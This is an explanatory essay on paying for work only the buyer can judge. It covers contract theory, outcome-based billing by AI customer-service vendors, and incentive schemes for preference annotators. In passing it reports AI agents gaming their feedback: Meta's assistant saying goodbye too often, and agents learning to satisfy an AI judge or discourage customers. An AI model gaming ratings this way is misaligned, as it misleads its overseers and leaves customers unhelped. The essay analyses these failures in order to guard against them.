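A hosting company's logs can show that a database arrived intact, but only the client knows whether a market survey was useful, and the client may owe nothing if it calls the survey useless. Economists study this problem as *subjective evaluation*, usually with an employer who alone judges the work and can avoid paying a bonus by rating it poorly. Fuchs (2005), in *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations*, gives the example of an analyst who writes a report for a boss. Both can count the pages, but only the boss knows how good the report is.

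### Money that leaves the buyer either way

Take the client who has set aside $200 for a survey. Suppose careful work costs the vendor an extra $80 and raises the chance of a useful survey from 50% to 90%. If the vendor gets the $200 only for a useful survey, careful work raises its expected pay by 40% of $200, or $80, which just covers the extra cost.

If the client keeps the $200 whenever it calls the survey useless, a client that cares only about money will always call it useless. The vendor will foresee this and take no care. *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation* (MacLeod, 2003) analyzed which contracts can still work, and Georgiadis's *Principal-Agent Problem with Subjective Evaluations* gives a short proof of the central result. If one verdict costs the client $200 and another costs $150, the client will always give the cheaper one, so honest reports are possible only if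 the client pays the same amount after every verdict. But if the vendor receives everything the client pays, the vendor's pay never varies either, and it has no reason to take care.

The contract therefore has to separate what the client pays from what the vendor receives. The client could always pay $200 into escrow. The money would go to the vendor if the survey was useful and to a charity if it wasn't. The client then gains nothing by lying, and the vendor still loses $200 if the survey is useless. Fuchs mentions that some baseball teams treat fines on players this way.

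Even careful work fails one time in ten, so the client and vendor together lose an average of $20 per survey. If care costs $c$ and raises the chance of success from $q$ to $p$, the average loss is

$$\frac{c\,(1-p)}{p-q}$$

Georgiadis shows that when the client can give several grades, the vendor should lose money only for the lowest one, which is the strongest evidence of carelessness. The vendor gets the same pay for every other grade.

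The money need not be wasted. Georgiadis suggests selling the right to it in advance to a third party, who here would pay $20 to receive the $200 if the verdict is bad. But the third party would then profit from bad verdicts and could share the money with a client who gave one. The vendor could likewise offer a client $50 for a good verdict. Although the client has no reason of its own to lie, it would have little reason to refuse either bribe because it has no stake in its verdict.

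*Stochastic Contracts and Subjective Evaluations* (Lang, 2022) discusses another weakness. After a bad verdict, the client and the vendor would both rather split the $200 than give it to charity. If the client expects to get half of it back, the client again has a reason to lie, because calling a good survey useless earns $100.

Lang's solution is to make the vendor's pay random after a bad verdict. For example, the vendor might get $200 for a good survey, and for a bad one a coin toss would decide between $400 and nothing. The client pays $200 on average in both cases. A freelancer who dislikes risk would work to avoid the coin toss, and once the coin has landed, whoever won has no reason to renegotiate. This requires the vendor to dislike risk more than the client does. A large AI vendor with 100,000 such jobs would hardly notice the coin tosses, while a small client might mind them a great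 deal.

The buyer and seller can sometimes adjust the amount of work instead. In *On The (Relative) Merits of Money Burning For Optimal Contracting*, Gonzalez-Morin and Martimort (2026) study a buyer who privately learns something about the seller's costs. They find that destroying money is rarely the best way to keep the buyer honest. It is usually better to link a higher payment to a larger delivery, so that the buyer is equally well off whatever it reports. An AI vendor could likewise reduce a customer's service when it reduces the bill. That won't work once the survey is finished, and Gonzalez-Morin and Martimort find that destroying money becomes more attractive when the seller must commit to the quantity early.

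### Repeated dealing, delayed reviews and prize pools

If the client and vendor expect to keep working together, the loss of future business can replace the payment to charity. Levin analyzed this case in 2003 for a buyer who reveals its verdict after every job. Suppose future orders are worth $2,000 to the survey vendor. If the client has a 10% chance of dropping the vendor after each useless survey, each one costs the vendor $200 on average, as before.

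The client also has to be willing to carry out its threat to end the relationship. It knows that careful work sometimes fails, so it would rather keep the vendor if the arrangement is still profitable. Fuchs therefore sets the price equal to the average value of the work, which leaves the client no better or worse off if it ends the relationship. Repeated dealing works only if the vendor has valuable future business to lose and the client doesn't mind leaving. Neither condition is likely to hold for a one-off job on a blockchain marketplace.

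Fuchs shows that the client can reduce the waste by reviewing many jobs together. The vendor loses money only if every job in the batch failed, so the sum at stake has to be larger:

| Surveys in one review | Sum the vendor loses if all fail | Chance that all fail despite care | Average loss per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | 10% | $20 |
| 2 | $2,000 | 1% | $20 |
| 3 | $20,000 | 0.1% | $20 |
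| 10 | $200 billion | 1 in 10 billion | $20 |

The average loss stays at $20 per review, or $10 per survey when a review covers two. The table also shows the method's limit, since nobody can put $200 billion at risk over ten surveys. When the penalty is ending the relationship, it can't exceed what the relationship is worth, so the review period has to stay fairly short.

The vendor also must not learn the results before the review. If it hears that the first survey was useful, it can no longer lose the money and has no reason to be careful with the second. Keeping the results from the vendor is hard with an AI agent, because the vendor can often read the logs. It also conflicts with the vendor's need to hear about failures early enough to fix them.

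A client with two or more vendors can commit to paying a fixed prize and choose only which vendor gets it. *Work Incentives, Hierarchy, and Internal Labor Markets* (Malcomson, 1984) argues that pay based on rankings can motivate workers even when a contract based on individual performance would be unenforceable. A business could divide its customer conversations between two AI vendors and pay a $400 bonus to whichever did better, tossing a coin if they tied. With the same costs and chances of success as before, taking care raises a vendor's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, which is worth $80. The client pays $400 whatever it reports, so it saves nothing by misreporting, and the full amount goes to a vendor.

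A prize works only if the client has no reason to favor one competitor. A client that owned shares in one vendor, or had secretly agreed to split the prize with it, would gain by ranking that vendor first. Fuchs adds that the competitors may collude against the client or try to undermine each other's work. Two AI vendors could agree to take less care, and each would still win half the time.

### How Intercom charges for Fin

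The software company Intercom sells businesses an AI customer-service agent called Fin. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a business pays $0.99 for each conversation that Fin resolves. Intercom counts a resolution as confirmed if the end customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks". It assumes a resolution if the customer leaves without asking for more help. For businesses that use Fin with another company's helpdesk software, Intercom waits 24 hours before assuming a resolution, according to its *Fin pricing*.

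On March 12, 2026, Intercom changed its billing unit from "resolutions" to "outcomes". It now also charges $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that the business designed to end in a handoff, for example to its billing team. It doesn't charge for a handoff that happens because Fin couldn't help, the customer asked for a person, or a general escalation rule applied. A business that wants Fin to pass on billing disputes therefore pays $0.99 for each handoff if it writes the instruction into a procedure, and nothing if it writes a general rule instead. With a general rule, though, Fin may do less of the preparatory work.

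The end customer's behavior determines the bill, but the business pays it to Intercom. An end customer who falsely says that an answer didn't help gets none of the $0.99. They may have another reason to lie, such as getting a person to reconsider a refund that Fin correctly refused, but they have much less reason to lie than a client who gets $200 back.

The business does have a financial motive to cheat. It could encourage satisfied customers to write again, because Intercom cancels the charge if they return to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. But somebody then has to answer them, and if that takes $5 of staff time, the business loses money. The $49 monthly plan for other helpdesks includes 50 resolutions, so businesses on that plan have even less reason to cheat until they use those up, because a false report about one of them saves nothing.

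Counting silence as success is likely to cause more errors than lying, and most of them favor Intercom. Sher confirms that Intercom charges for a customer who leaves frustrated after an answer, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes them to a person. Intercom can charge even when the customer asked for a person, because a business can have Fin collect more information first, and if the customer leaves without giving it, the conversation counts as resolved. On the phone, Intercom counts an outcome once Fin has given at least one answer and the call has ended. But Intercom doesn't charge if Fin's last message was a clarifying question.

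Suppose that Fin answers 1,000 people and solves the problem for 600 of them, 30 of whom ask a further question anyway. Of the 400 whose problem it doesn't solve, half ask for more help and half give up. Intercom then charges $762.30 for 770 conversations, of which 570 were successes and 200 were failures. If Intercom charged only when customers said thank you, and a fifth of the satisfied customers did, it could bill for only 120 of its 600 successes.

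A predictable bias partly amounts to a higher price. The business in the example pays about $1.27 per solved problem, which may still be a bargain. The bias does more damage to the vendor's incentives, because Intercom earns the same 99 cents for each extra person who gives up as for each extra person whose problem Fin solves.

Intercom limits this conflict of interest in two ways. It advises businesses to set rules that pass frustrated customers to staff, which reduces Intercom's revenue, and it lets businesses list every conversation they were charged for. Intercom's Lynch says in Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* that buyers can "review it, and validate the value themselves". However, a transcript often doesn't show why a customer stopped writing.

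### Other vendors' definitions

Other companies that sell similar agents define success differently. HubSpot has charged $0.50 per resolved conversation since April 14, 2026, and $1 for each sales lead its agent recommends contacting. The second charge depends on the agent's recommendation, so HubSpot earns more if the agent is less selective, at least until the buyer notices the leads are poor.

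Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* lists resolved conversations, saved cancellations and extra sales as billable outcomes. Sierra usually charges nothing for an unresolved conversation. A sale or a continuing subscription leaves a record in the business's accounts, so it is harder to dispute than a resolved conversation. But the record doesn't show whether the agent persuaded the subscriber to stay or made canceling so tedious that they gave up.

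Zendesk, which introduced its current billing tiers on May 18, 2026, also waits for the customer to stop replying, but then has a large language model check the conversation. After 72 hours without a follow-up, the model decides whether the AI agent satisfied the customer's request. If the model decides it did, Zendesk counts a "verified resolution" against the allowance the business has paid for. If not, Zendesk counts a "contained resolution", which doesn't use the allowance. If a customer gave up after an obviously useless answer, the conversation would probably count as contained. In the example with 1,000 people, a model that caught half of the 200 silent failures and rejected no successes would reduce billable conversations from 770 to 670.

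### The buyer, the vendor's AI or a neutral checker as judge

A vendor that takes the buyer's word that a result was bad and refunds the charge is using the contract that fails in MacLeod's model. This may still work for a 99-cent charge, because many people won't lie for so little and a business would need thousands of false reports to save much, but it is much riskier for a $200 survey.

The vendor could instead charge for every job and split the fees for jobs reported as failed equally among its customers. With 1,000 customers, one who reports that a $200 job failed gets back only 20 cents, whether or not the report is true. This wastes no money and leaves little reason to lie, but it also removes much of the appeal of paying by result. In the Stripe interview, Intercom recalls that when it launched Fin in 2023, buyers were reluctant to pay for something that might not work.

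If the vendor's own AI judges the results, the buyer can't save money by lying, but the vendor can earn more if the judge is lenient. Although the model itself has no financial motive, the vendor chooses the model, its instructions and how much evidence of success it requires. Zendesk's check has this weakness, but its free category shows that the company is willing to give up some revenue. Fin's pricing for sales conversations creates a larger temptation. Fin decides whether a prospective buyer meets the business's criteria, and Intercom charges $9.99 if so and $0.99 if not.

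An AI judge can also favor the vendor by mistake. If it resembles the model that gave a wrong answer, it may judge that answer correct. It sees only the text, so it can't tell whether a promised refund arrived.

The third possibility is a neutral checker. Fuchs suggests a supervisor who earns a fixed wage whatever rating they give, and so has no financial reason to lie. To save money, the supervisor could check a random sample, and the vendor could base the whole bill on the result. Suppose an AI agent handles 10,000 conversations a month and the supervisor examines 400 of them, partly by asking the end customers a few days later whether their problem was solved. If 70% of those were successes, the business pays for 7,000 conversations, or $6,930 at $0.99 each. Sampling error could move the bill by about $445 either way.

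This gives the vendor the right incentive, because its expected income rises when the agent solves a problem and not when a customer gives up. The business has no report to falsify. But 400 checks at $5 each cost $2,000, or 29% of the bill. For a business with 100,000 conversations, they would cost only about 3%. Smaller businesses would need to either share a checker or keep the reports and audit a few of them, with a penalty large enough to deter lying.

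Somebody also has to choose and pay the checker. A checker who hopes the vendor will renew their contract is no longer neutral, and Fuchs warns that either side may offer bribes. The business and the vendor could reduce these risks by splitting the fee, hiring the checker for a fixed term and drawing the sample by a method that neither controls. A checker still can't settle whether a client should have liked a survey that met every written requirement.

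### When billing reports become training labels

A vendor that bills by result collects a verdict on every job, and these verdicts are attractive as training data. But if the vendor trains on them, a customer who calls good work bad to avoid one fee also gives the model a false label, which may make its work worse for everyone.

False reports do the most damage when they are more common for some kinds of work than for others. Suppose a customer wants to move a database, and an agent can either move it for $50 or write instructions for $2. The move succeeds 90% of the time, and the instructions work for 60% of customers. If customers falsely report a third of all successes as failures, the reported success rates are 60% and 40%, so the move still looks better. But customers have more reason to lie to avoid a $50 charge than a $2 one. If they lie about half of the successful moves and none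 of the successful instructions, the reported rates are 45% and 60%, and training will push the agent towards writing instructions.

More generally, suppose the better approach succeeds with probability $a$ and the worse one with probability $b$, and customers misreport shares $\ell_a$ and $\ell_b$ of the successes. Their reports favor the worse approach when

$$a\,(1-\ell_a) < b\,(1-\ell_b)$$

In the database example, customers who are honest about the instructions have to lie about more than a third of the successful moves.

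Counting a customer's silence as success can distort training even if nobody lies. Suppose a customer-service agent can answer in two styles and, for simplicity, that customers ask for more help only if their problem is still unsolved.

| Style of answer | Problems solved | Unsolved cases in which the customer asks again | Conversations billed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invites further questions | 70% | 80% | 76% |
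| Suggests that nothing more can be done | 55% | 30% | 86.5% |

A model trained on these billing records would learn the second style, which solves fewer problems. Similarly, Meta's assistant learned to say goodbye too often because the ratings it trained on rewarded the end of a conversation. The vendor also earns about $10 more per 100 conversations from the second style, so it has less reason to look for this fault than for false complaints, which cost it money.

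Billing measures can influence an agent even if the agent isn't trained on them. According to OpenAI, Zendesk tracks the resolution rate, among other measures, after it deploys a model, and can test and deploy a new model in under 24 hours. If its resolution rate counts people who give up, choosing models by that rate could favor a style that discourages customers, just as training on it could. An agent trained on an AI judge's verdicts may instead learn to write whatever the judge accepts, so that the bill and the measured quality both rise while customers are no better off.

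The simplest protection is to keep billing reports out of the training data. The vendor can train instead on the neutral checker's sample or on the opinions of end customers, who don't pay the bill. Even 400 checked conversations would help the vendor estimate how often billing reports are wrong for each kind of work. Reports from customers who pay the same whatever they report are also safer to train on, because lying saves them little or nothing.

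A vendor that still wants the paying customer's opinion can ask again once the invoice is final. A business that saved $50 by falsely reporting that a database move had failed might then admit that it went well, especially if it wants the agent to keep doing such moves. But it will do so only if it trusts the vendor not to reopen the bill. If the vendor uses a later answer to dispute an earlier one even once, customers will learn to repeat their false reports.

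## Paid annotators and labels with no right answer

A company cannot verify which of two replies a paid annotator truly preferred, whereas an insurer can find out whether a car was stolen. But the company can check whether the annotator read the replies, because random clicks leave a pattern in the data.

### Reading or flipping a coin

Liu and colleagues model an annotator who reads each pair of replies carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise picks one at random. Careful readers still differ in taste. If a share $p$ of them would choose the first reply, this annotator chooses it with probability $\eta p + (1-\eta)/2$.

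The company wants to know $\eta$ but sees only labels. It can compare some of them with a standard and count the matches. If a careful reader matches the standard with probability $m$, and a coin flip matches it half the time, the annotator's expected score is

$$\eta m + \frac{1-\eta}{2} = \frac{1+c\,\eta}{2}, \qquad c = 2m-1$$

Someone who never reads scores 50% on any such check. The closer $c$ is to 1, the more informative the check is, and $c$ depends on the standard.

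One way to check an annotator's label is to compare it with an expert's label for the same pair. If a share $p$ of careful annotators and a share $p_e$ of experts prefer the first reply, a careful annotator matches the expert with probability $p\,p_e + (1-p)(1-p_e)$. When both shares are 73%, this probability is only 61%, so a careful annotator and an expert disagree on about four such pairs in ten.

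The company can also check annotators against their own earlier labels by giving them some pairs twice and counting how often the two labels agree. Liu and colleagues call this self-consistency monitoring. They write a careful annotator's match rate as $1-\delta/2$, where $\delta$ allows for people who change their minds.

A *golden question* is a pair whose answer is nearly certain, so almost every careful reader gets it right.

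Suppose the company wants to distinguish an annotator who reads every pair from one who reads 80% of them, with at most about a 5% chance of error in either direction. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites agreement rates of 76% among annotators at OpenAI and 63% at Anthropic. For the expert check, the table treats these as the rates at which careful readers match an expert. The other match rates are invented.

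| Standard | Score if the annotator reads 80% | Score if the annotator reads everything | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, 63% agreement | 60.4% | 63% | about 3,800 |
| Expert, 76% agreement | 70.8% | 76% | about 780 |
| The annotator's own earlier label | 86% | 95% | about 110 |
| Golden questions | 89.2% | 99% | about 57 |

Catching someone who reads nothing is much easier. With 76% agreement, about 35 expert checks are enough.

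### What each check gets wrong

Simple counts of agreement ignore some information, because a disagreement on a clear pair is stronger evidence of carelessness than one on a close call. Liu and colleagues therefore calculated how well the best possible test could do given exactly how the population splits on every pair. On three of the four preference datasets they examined, even that test requires between 100 and 500 checks per annotator. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, the experts would have to redo a large part of the work. The company could instead hire the experts to do the labeling, but it would then need a way to check them.

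Companies use expert checks to select annotators. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI's 2022 work on training models with human feedback included a "soft" rejection of annotators who agreed with the designers less than 75% of the time. A careful annotator whose true agreement rate was 76% would score below 75% on more than a third of 100-question tests. The rule also selects people who share the designers' tastes, which suits a company that wants annotators to apply its designers' judgment but not one that wants to learn what the public prefers.

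Self-consistency monitoring avoids this problem because a person with unusual tastes can still be consistent. It is also cheaper, since the company pays for repeated labels at the annotator's rate. Liu and colleagues show that a self-consistency check gives more information than an expert check whenever careful annotators agree with themselves more often than with the expert. Expert checks can be better when the pairs are clear and the expert shares the annotator's tastes.

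But the model assumes that careless people choose at random. An annotator who always picks the longer reply without reading either will be perfectly consistent. The company can catch people who always click on the left by swapping the replies the second time, but swapping doesn't expose a preference for length.

Inconsistency isn't always carelessness, either. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that people often answer questions they have no settled opinion on. In two datasets, they found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions instead of canceling out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A company that filters out inconsistent annotators to remove noise may therefore also change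 what its model learns about harm.

Golden questions need the fewest checks in the table, but someone has to select them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a second paper by the same lead researcher, gives two criteria. The answer should be nearly certain, and the question should look like all the others so that annotators can't read only the golden ones. The researchers propose picking the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident, then having people review the selection. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model's preference matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth.

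The recommended number of golden questions is a few tens, up to about a hundred, because annotators can learn to recognize a small set. Even a well-hidden set tests only easy pairs, so an annotator who skims can get those right and still guess on the close ones, where reading matters most.

### A bonus or a sliding scale

Once the company has a score, it can pay for it. It might add a fixed bonus to the base pay of everyone who passes a test, or let pay rise steadily with the score. Economists compare such schemes with an ideal in which the company could see how carefully each person reads and pay for exactly that. With $n$ checks per annotator, Liu and colleagues find that the company's shortfall from the ideal shrinks at these rates:

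$$\text{bonus: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}} \qquad\qquad \text{sliding scale: } \frac{1}{n}$$

Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the shortfall to a quarter under a sliding scale, but only to about 44% under a bonus. The company would need about 1,060 checks to reach a quarter with a bonus. Liu and colleagues prove that no payment scheme can make the shortfall shrink faster than the $1/n$ rate. But the rates don't give the shortfall in dollars, so a bonus could still be good enough in practice.

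Ordinary statistics suggests that a bonus should do far better than this. Suppose the pass mark is 90% and an annotator is careful enough to have a 95% chance of getting each golden question right. With 100 questions, the annotator loses the bonus through bad luck about 1% of the time. With 400, this happens less than once in 10,000 tests. The risk of an unfair result falls exponentially as the number of questions grows, as long as the annotator's behavior stays the same.

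But an annotator who knows that the test has become more accurate can get by with a smaller safety margin. With 400 questions, someone who relaxes to 93% still fails only about 1% of the time, so the extra checks mostly let the annotator read less. The company can raise the pass mark, but then annotators again aim just above it and some careful ones miss the bonus by chance. Annotators who dislike risk want higher pay to accept that chance, and the company loses money on this extra pay. If annotators didn't mind risk, a suitable sliding scale would reach the ideal with a single check, because they would care only about average pay.

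How steep the scale has to be depends on the check. Suppose that reading an extra tenth of the pairs costs an annotator $9 worth of effort. With the repeated pairs in the table, this raises the expected score by 4.5 points, so pay has to rise by $2 per point. With an expert who agrees with careful readers 76% of the time, the score rises by only 2.6 points and pay has to rise by about $3.50 per point, which leaves more of the annotator's income to luck. In Liu and colleagues' formula, the value of one check is proportional to

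$$\frac{c^2}{1-c^2\eta^2}$$

If the company is aiming for annotators who read 90% of the pairs, one repeated pair is worth nearly seven expert checks.

A bonus has the advantage of setting a clear standard. Liu, Cai and colleagues note that a sliding scale gives the company less control over how much care each annotator takes.

### Golden questions on Prolific

Liu, Cai and colleagues tested golden questions with 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers hire study participants. Each person chose the safer reply in each of nine pairs. Two of the nine were golden, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. The golden questions looked like the rest for 45 people, while the other 45 saw the same two questions with a sentence that identified them as attention checks and stated which reply to select.

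The researchers then looked at the other seven pairs, which also had fairly clear answers.

| Golden questions | Accuracy of people who got both right | Accuracy of people who missed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like the rest | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised questions separated careful from careless people somewhat better, as the theory predicts. But the evidence is thin, because the two gaps differ by only four points and a single answer out of seven changes a person's accuracy by 14. The experiment also can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, since everybody was offered one. All the scored pairs had fairly clear answers, so it didn't test the close calls on which companies most need people's opinions.

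### Paying for the right kind of agreement

Without experts or golden questions, a company can compare annotators with one another. Paying them simply to agree is a mistake, as Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) show in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* with an example that also applies to chatbot replies. In the chatbot version, half of all replies are of a kind that 85% of readers like, and the other half are of a kind that 45% like. A reader who dislikes a reply should suspect that it is the weaker kind, but the next reader still has a 53.6% chance of liking it. If the company pays for agreement, the first reader will therefore earn more on average by claiming to like the reply.

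Their solution, *peer prediction*, uses each reader's report to forecast the next reader's. If a reader reports "like", the company calculates a 71.2% probability that the next reader will like the reply. If the reader reports "dislike", the probability is 53.6%. The company then pays the reader according to the probability that the forecast assigned to the next reader's actual report. One suitable formula is $2 plus the natural logarithm of that probability. A reader who dislikes the reply expects $1.31 for saying so and $1.24 for claiming to like it, because the honest report produces the forecast that this reader believes. The annotators don't need to do these calculations, but they have to trust the company to do them properly.

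Reading the replies adds little to an annotator's pay. Someone who reads and reports honestly earns $1.37 on average, and someone who says "like" every time without reading earns $1.34 if the others are honest. To compensate for 25 cents' worth of effort, the company has to increase the variable part of the pay more than tenfold. The pay for a single "like" then varies by about $9 depending on what one other person reports. Miller and colleagues suggest averaging over several other readers, which reduces the variation due to luck in who the other reader is but not the uncertainty about which kind of reply is being rated.

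The company also has to know how common each kind of reply is. The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, avoids this by asking every respondent two questions: what they think, and how they expect others to answer. An answer earns

$$\ln\frac{\text{share of people who gave it}}{\text{average predicted share}}$$

where the average is a geometric mean. A separate payment rewards accurate predictions.

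Suppose 45% of readers like a reply. Those who like it predict that 71.2% of others will too, and those who dislike it predict 53.6%. The average predicted share for "dislike" is then 37.5%, but 55% of people give that answer, so it scores +0.38. "Like" scores −0.30. A reader doesn't know which kind of reply it is, so their expected score averages over both kinds. Someone who dislikes the reply expects +0.15 for telling the truth and −0.19 for lying. Honesty scores higher on average because holding an opinion is itself evidence that others share it, so people who hold it expect it to be more common than the average person predicts.

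*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes tests in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognized. A third of the items were invented. The scoring heavily penalized claims to recognize those, and people answered more truthfully when their pay depended on their scores. This is encouraging, but whether someone recognizes a name has a right answer, and the researchers could check it only because they had invented some of the names.

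Both methods assume that an annotator's reaction is evidence of how others will react. A patient with a rare disease who expects most readers to like the standard answer will therefore lose money, on average, by saying it is wrong. Miller and colleagues suggest modeling different types of annotator or letting annotators report what else they know, but this makes the scheme harder to run and explain.

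### When everyone gives the same empty answer

Honesty is an equilibrium under peer prediction, but not the only one. If all the annotators in the example say "like" without reading, the outcome forecast at 71.2% happens every time and everyone earns $1.66, compared with $1.37 for honest work. No annotator would gain by being the only one to read, so this is also an equilibrium. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) still lists such equilibria among the method's known weaknesses.

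Miller and colleagues offer several defenses against collusion. The company can make annotators fund one another's payments, so that they can't all earn more by colluding, although colluding would still save them the effort of reading. It can also wait until the reports are in to choose which annotators to compare, or have an outside expert examine suspicious patterns.

Later researchers changed the payment itself, mostly by basing it on answers to several questions. According to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), Dasgupta and Ghosh designed such a scheme in 2013 for questions with two possible answers, and honest reporting is its highest-paying equilibrium. The 2016 paper extended the approach to questions with more answers. These schemes treat the questions as interchangeable, which doesn't suit comparisons, because if most people prefer reply A to B and B to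 C, they will probably prefer A to C as well.

In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) use that pattern to design a payment for preference labels. One annotator compares reply A with reply B, a second compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. Each says whether the first-named or the second-named reply is better. The first annotator earns $1 for giving the same answer as the second and loses $1 for giving the same answer as the third.

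To see why this works, suppose that everyone ranks the replies identically and all rankings are equally likely. If an annotator finds A better than B, there is a two-in-three chance that C beats B and a one-in-three chance that C beats A. On average, the annotator therefore earns 33 cents by answering honestly and loses 33 cents by giving the opposite answer. If everyone always says that the first-named reply is better, the bonus and the penalty cancel and they earn nothing.

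Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium for a broad family of preference models, including Bradley-Terry, and that no equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy pays more. Annotators earn exactly as much if they all reverse their answers as if they are all honest, though a few golden questions would reveal the reversal. The proof doesn't rule out a better-paid arrangement in which only some annotators collude. In two real datasets, one on sushi and one on music, honest answers paid better than false ones even though the data didn't fit the assumptions perfectly.

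Other designs aim to make honesty the best choice whatever others do, which *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) calls "dominantly truthful". One approach pays annotators according to how much information their answers carry about a peer's answers. If the peer always clicks the same button, there is nothing to predict, so neither earns anything from the comparison. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) had already shown how to do this with a fixed number of questions.

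### Annotators who ask a chatbot

All these methods assume that good labels come from a person who has read the replies. An annotator can now paste both replies into a chatbot and copy its verdict. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers in language technology and related fields. Of these, 44% had noticed language model use in their crowdsourced data. Most of this group had expected it, but half were unsure what precautions to take.

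The survey covered written answers and measured only the chatbot use that researchers noticed, so it doesn't show how many preference annotators use chatbots. Chatbot use is probably harder to detect in preference labels. The researchers mostly relied on distinctive writing style and suspiciously fast completion, but a preference label is a single click, and annotators can wait before clicking to avoid seeming too fast.

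An annotator who secretly uses a chatbot may well look better than an honest one. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), researchers recruited 165 Americans online to classify texts for tasks from 14 published papers, and took steps to stop them from using chatbots. Language models agreed with human coders about as closely as the coders agreed with one another, while the recruits agreed with the coders less. These tasks had written rules and were not questions of taste, but the results suggest that checking labels against an expert's would tend to favor the annotator who cheats.

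The other checks are no better at catching annotators who copy a chatbot. A chatbot with little randomness in its output gives the same verdict when a pair is repeated. It should also do well on golden questions, particularly if another language model picked them for being easy. Peer prediction rewards answers that help predict other answers, whether a person or a chatbot produced them, and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) already uses a version of it to score language models. In Liu and colleagues' model, an annotator who copies a chatbot would seem to read nearly everything. The company would pay a bonus for labels it could have generated itself for less, and would train its model on a chatbot's preferences while believing they were people's.

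A company could look for annotators who consistently agree with a particular chatbot on pairs of replies where people are evenly divided. Someone with independent tastes should agree with it about half the time, and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of agreeing on 36 or more of 40 such pairs. But some people honestly like the same long, orderly replies that chatbots favor, so a high match rate justifies a closer look but not a ban. An annotator who relies on the chatbot can also avoid detection by occasionally overriding its choice.

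### Consistent annotators with an agenda

Annotators who want to move the model in some direction can pass all of these checks while reading every word. Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, ten of which concern a company that secretly pays for favorable labels. The annotator labels the other 990 honestly but always picks the reply that flatters the company on the ten, even when a pair is repeated. The golden questions are about other subjects. If experts check a random 100 of the pairs, their sample will include one of the ten on average, and a disagreement there will look like a difference of taste, since careful people disagree with experts on at least a quarter of pairs.

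Peer prediction at least makes lying cost the annotator money. Miller and colleagues point out that the company running the scheme can scale up the payments until honesty is worth more than any outside interest, if it knows how large that interest might be. In their example, claiming to like a bad reply costs the annotator about 7 cents. If the outside company pays $500 for the ten labels, or $50 each, the developer would have to multiply the varying part of the pay by more than 700. An honest annotator's pay for a single label would then vary by over $600, depending on one other annotator's opinion.

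## Reporters who want to steer the model: how reports are combined

Some people misreport because they want the model to behave differently, for instance to joke more or to praise a certain company. An audit can't establish what they really prefer, but the developer can combine everyone's reports in a way that leaves people less to gain from exaggerating.

Suppose five people rate how humorous a chatbot should be from 0 to 10, and their true preferences are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. If they answer honestly and the developer uses the average, the result is 5. The person who wants 7 can raise it to 5.6 by answering 10. If the others exaggerate too, the developer ends up with mostly 0s and 10s. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* that a single person can move the average anywhere on a scale without limits.

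The median, or middle answer, is also 5. But the person who wants 7 can't raise it by answering 10, because their answer is already above the middle, and an answer below 5 would only lower it. The same reasoning applies to the others, so the median is strategyproof if everybody prefers results closer to their own target. With an even number of people, averaging the two middle answers can let someone gain by misreporting. If one person wants 0 and another wants 1, the first can get exactly 0 by answering −1. The developer can prevent this by adding one fixed, fictitious answer.

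### From one trait to many

The developer could take the median report for each of a chatbot's traits separately. This rule is strategyproof, meaning that no individual can gain by lying, if people care about each trait independently. For two traits, *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) lists theorems showing that medians of this kind are the only strategyproof rules that treat everyone alike and meet other basic conditions.

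The combined result may suit nobody, though. If three people are dividing a reply between explanation, examples and warnings, one may want only explanation, another only examples and the third only warnings. The median share for each component is then zero, so the reply is empty.

The *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's targets, gives each part a third. But people can manipulate it by misreporting their targets. In a simple example from El-Mhamdi and colleagues, a voter who reports honestly ends up about 15% further from their target than if they had lied, and in contrived cases the ratio between the two distances can be arbitrarily large. A voter gains a lot from lying only if their target is in a very precise place, so strong reasons to lie are probably rare. They are most likely where opinion is polarized on a trait that the voter cares about a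 lot.

### One strategic labeler

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan, Mandal and Kwiatkowska study this problem for preference labels. Each of $k$ labelers receives a fixed set of $n$ pairs of replies and picks one reply from each pair. A labeler's satisfaction with a reply is a weighted sum of its $d$ measurable features. Honest labelers choose randomly according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using their own weights, while a strategic labeler chooses as if they had different weights. The developer wants to maximize the labelers' average satisfaction, called *welfare*.

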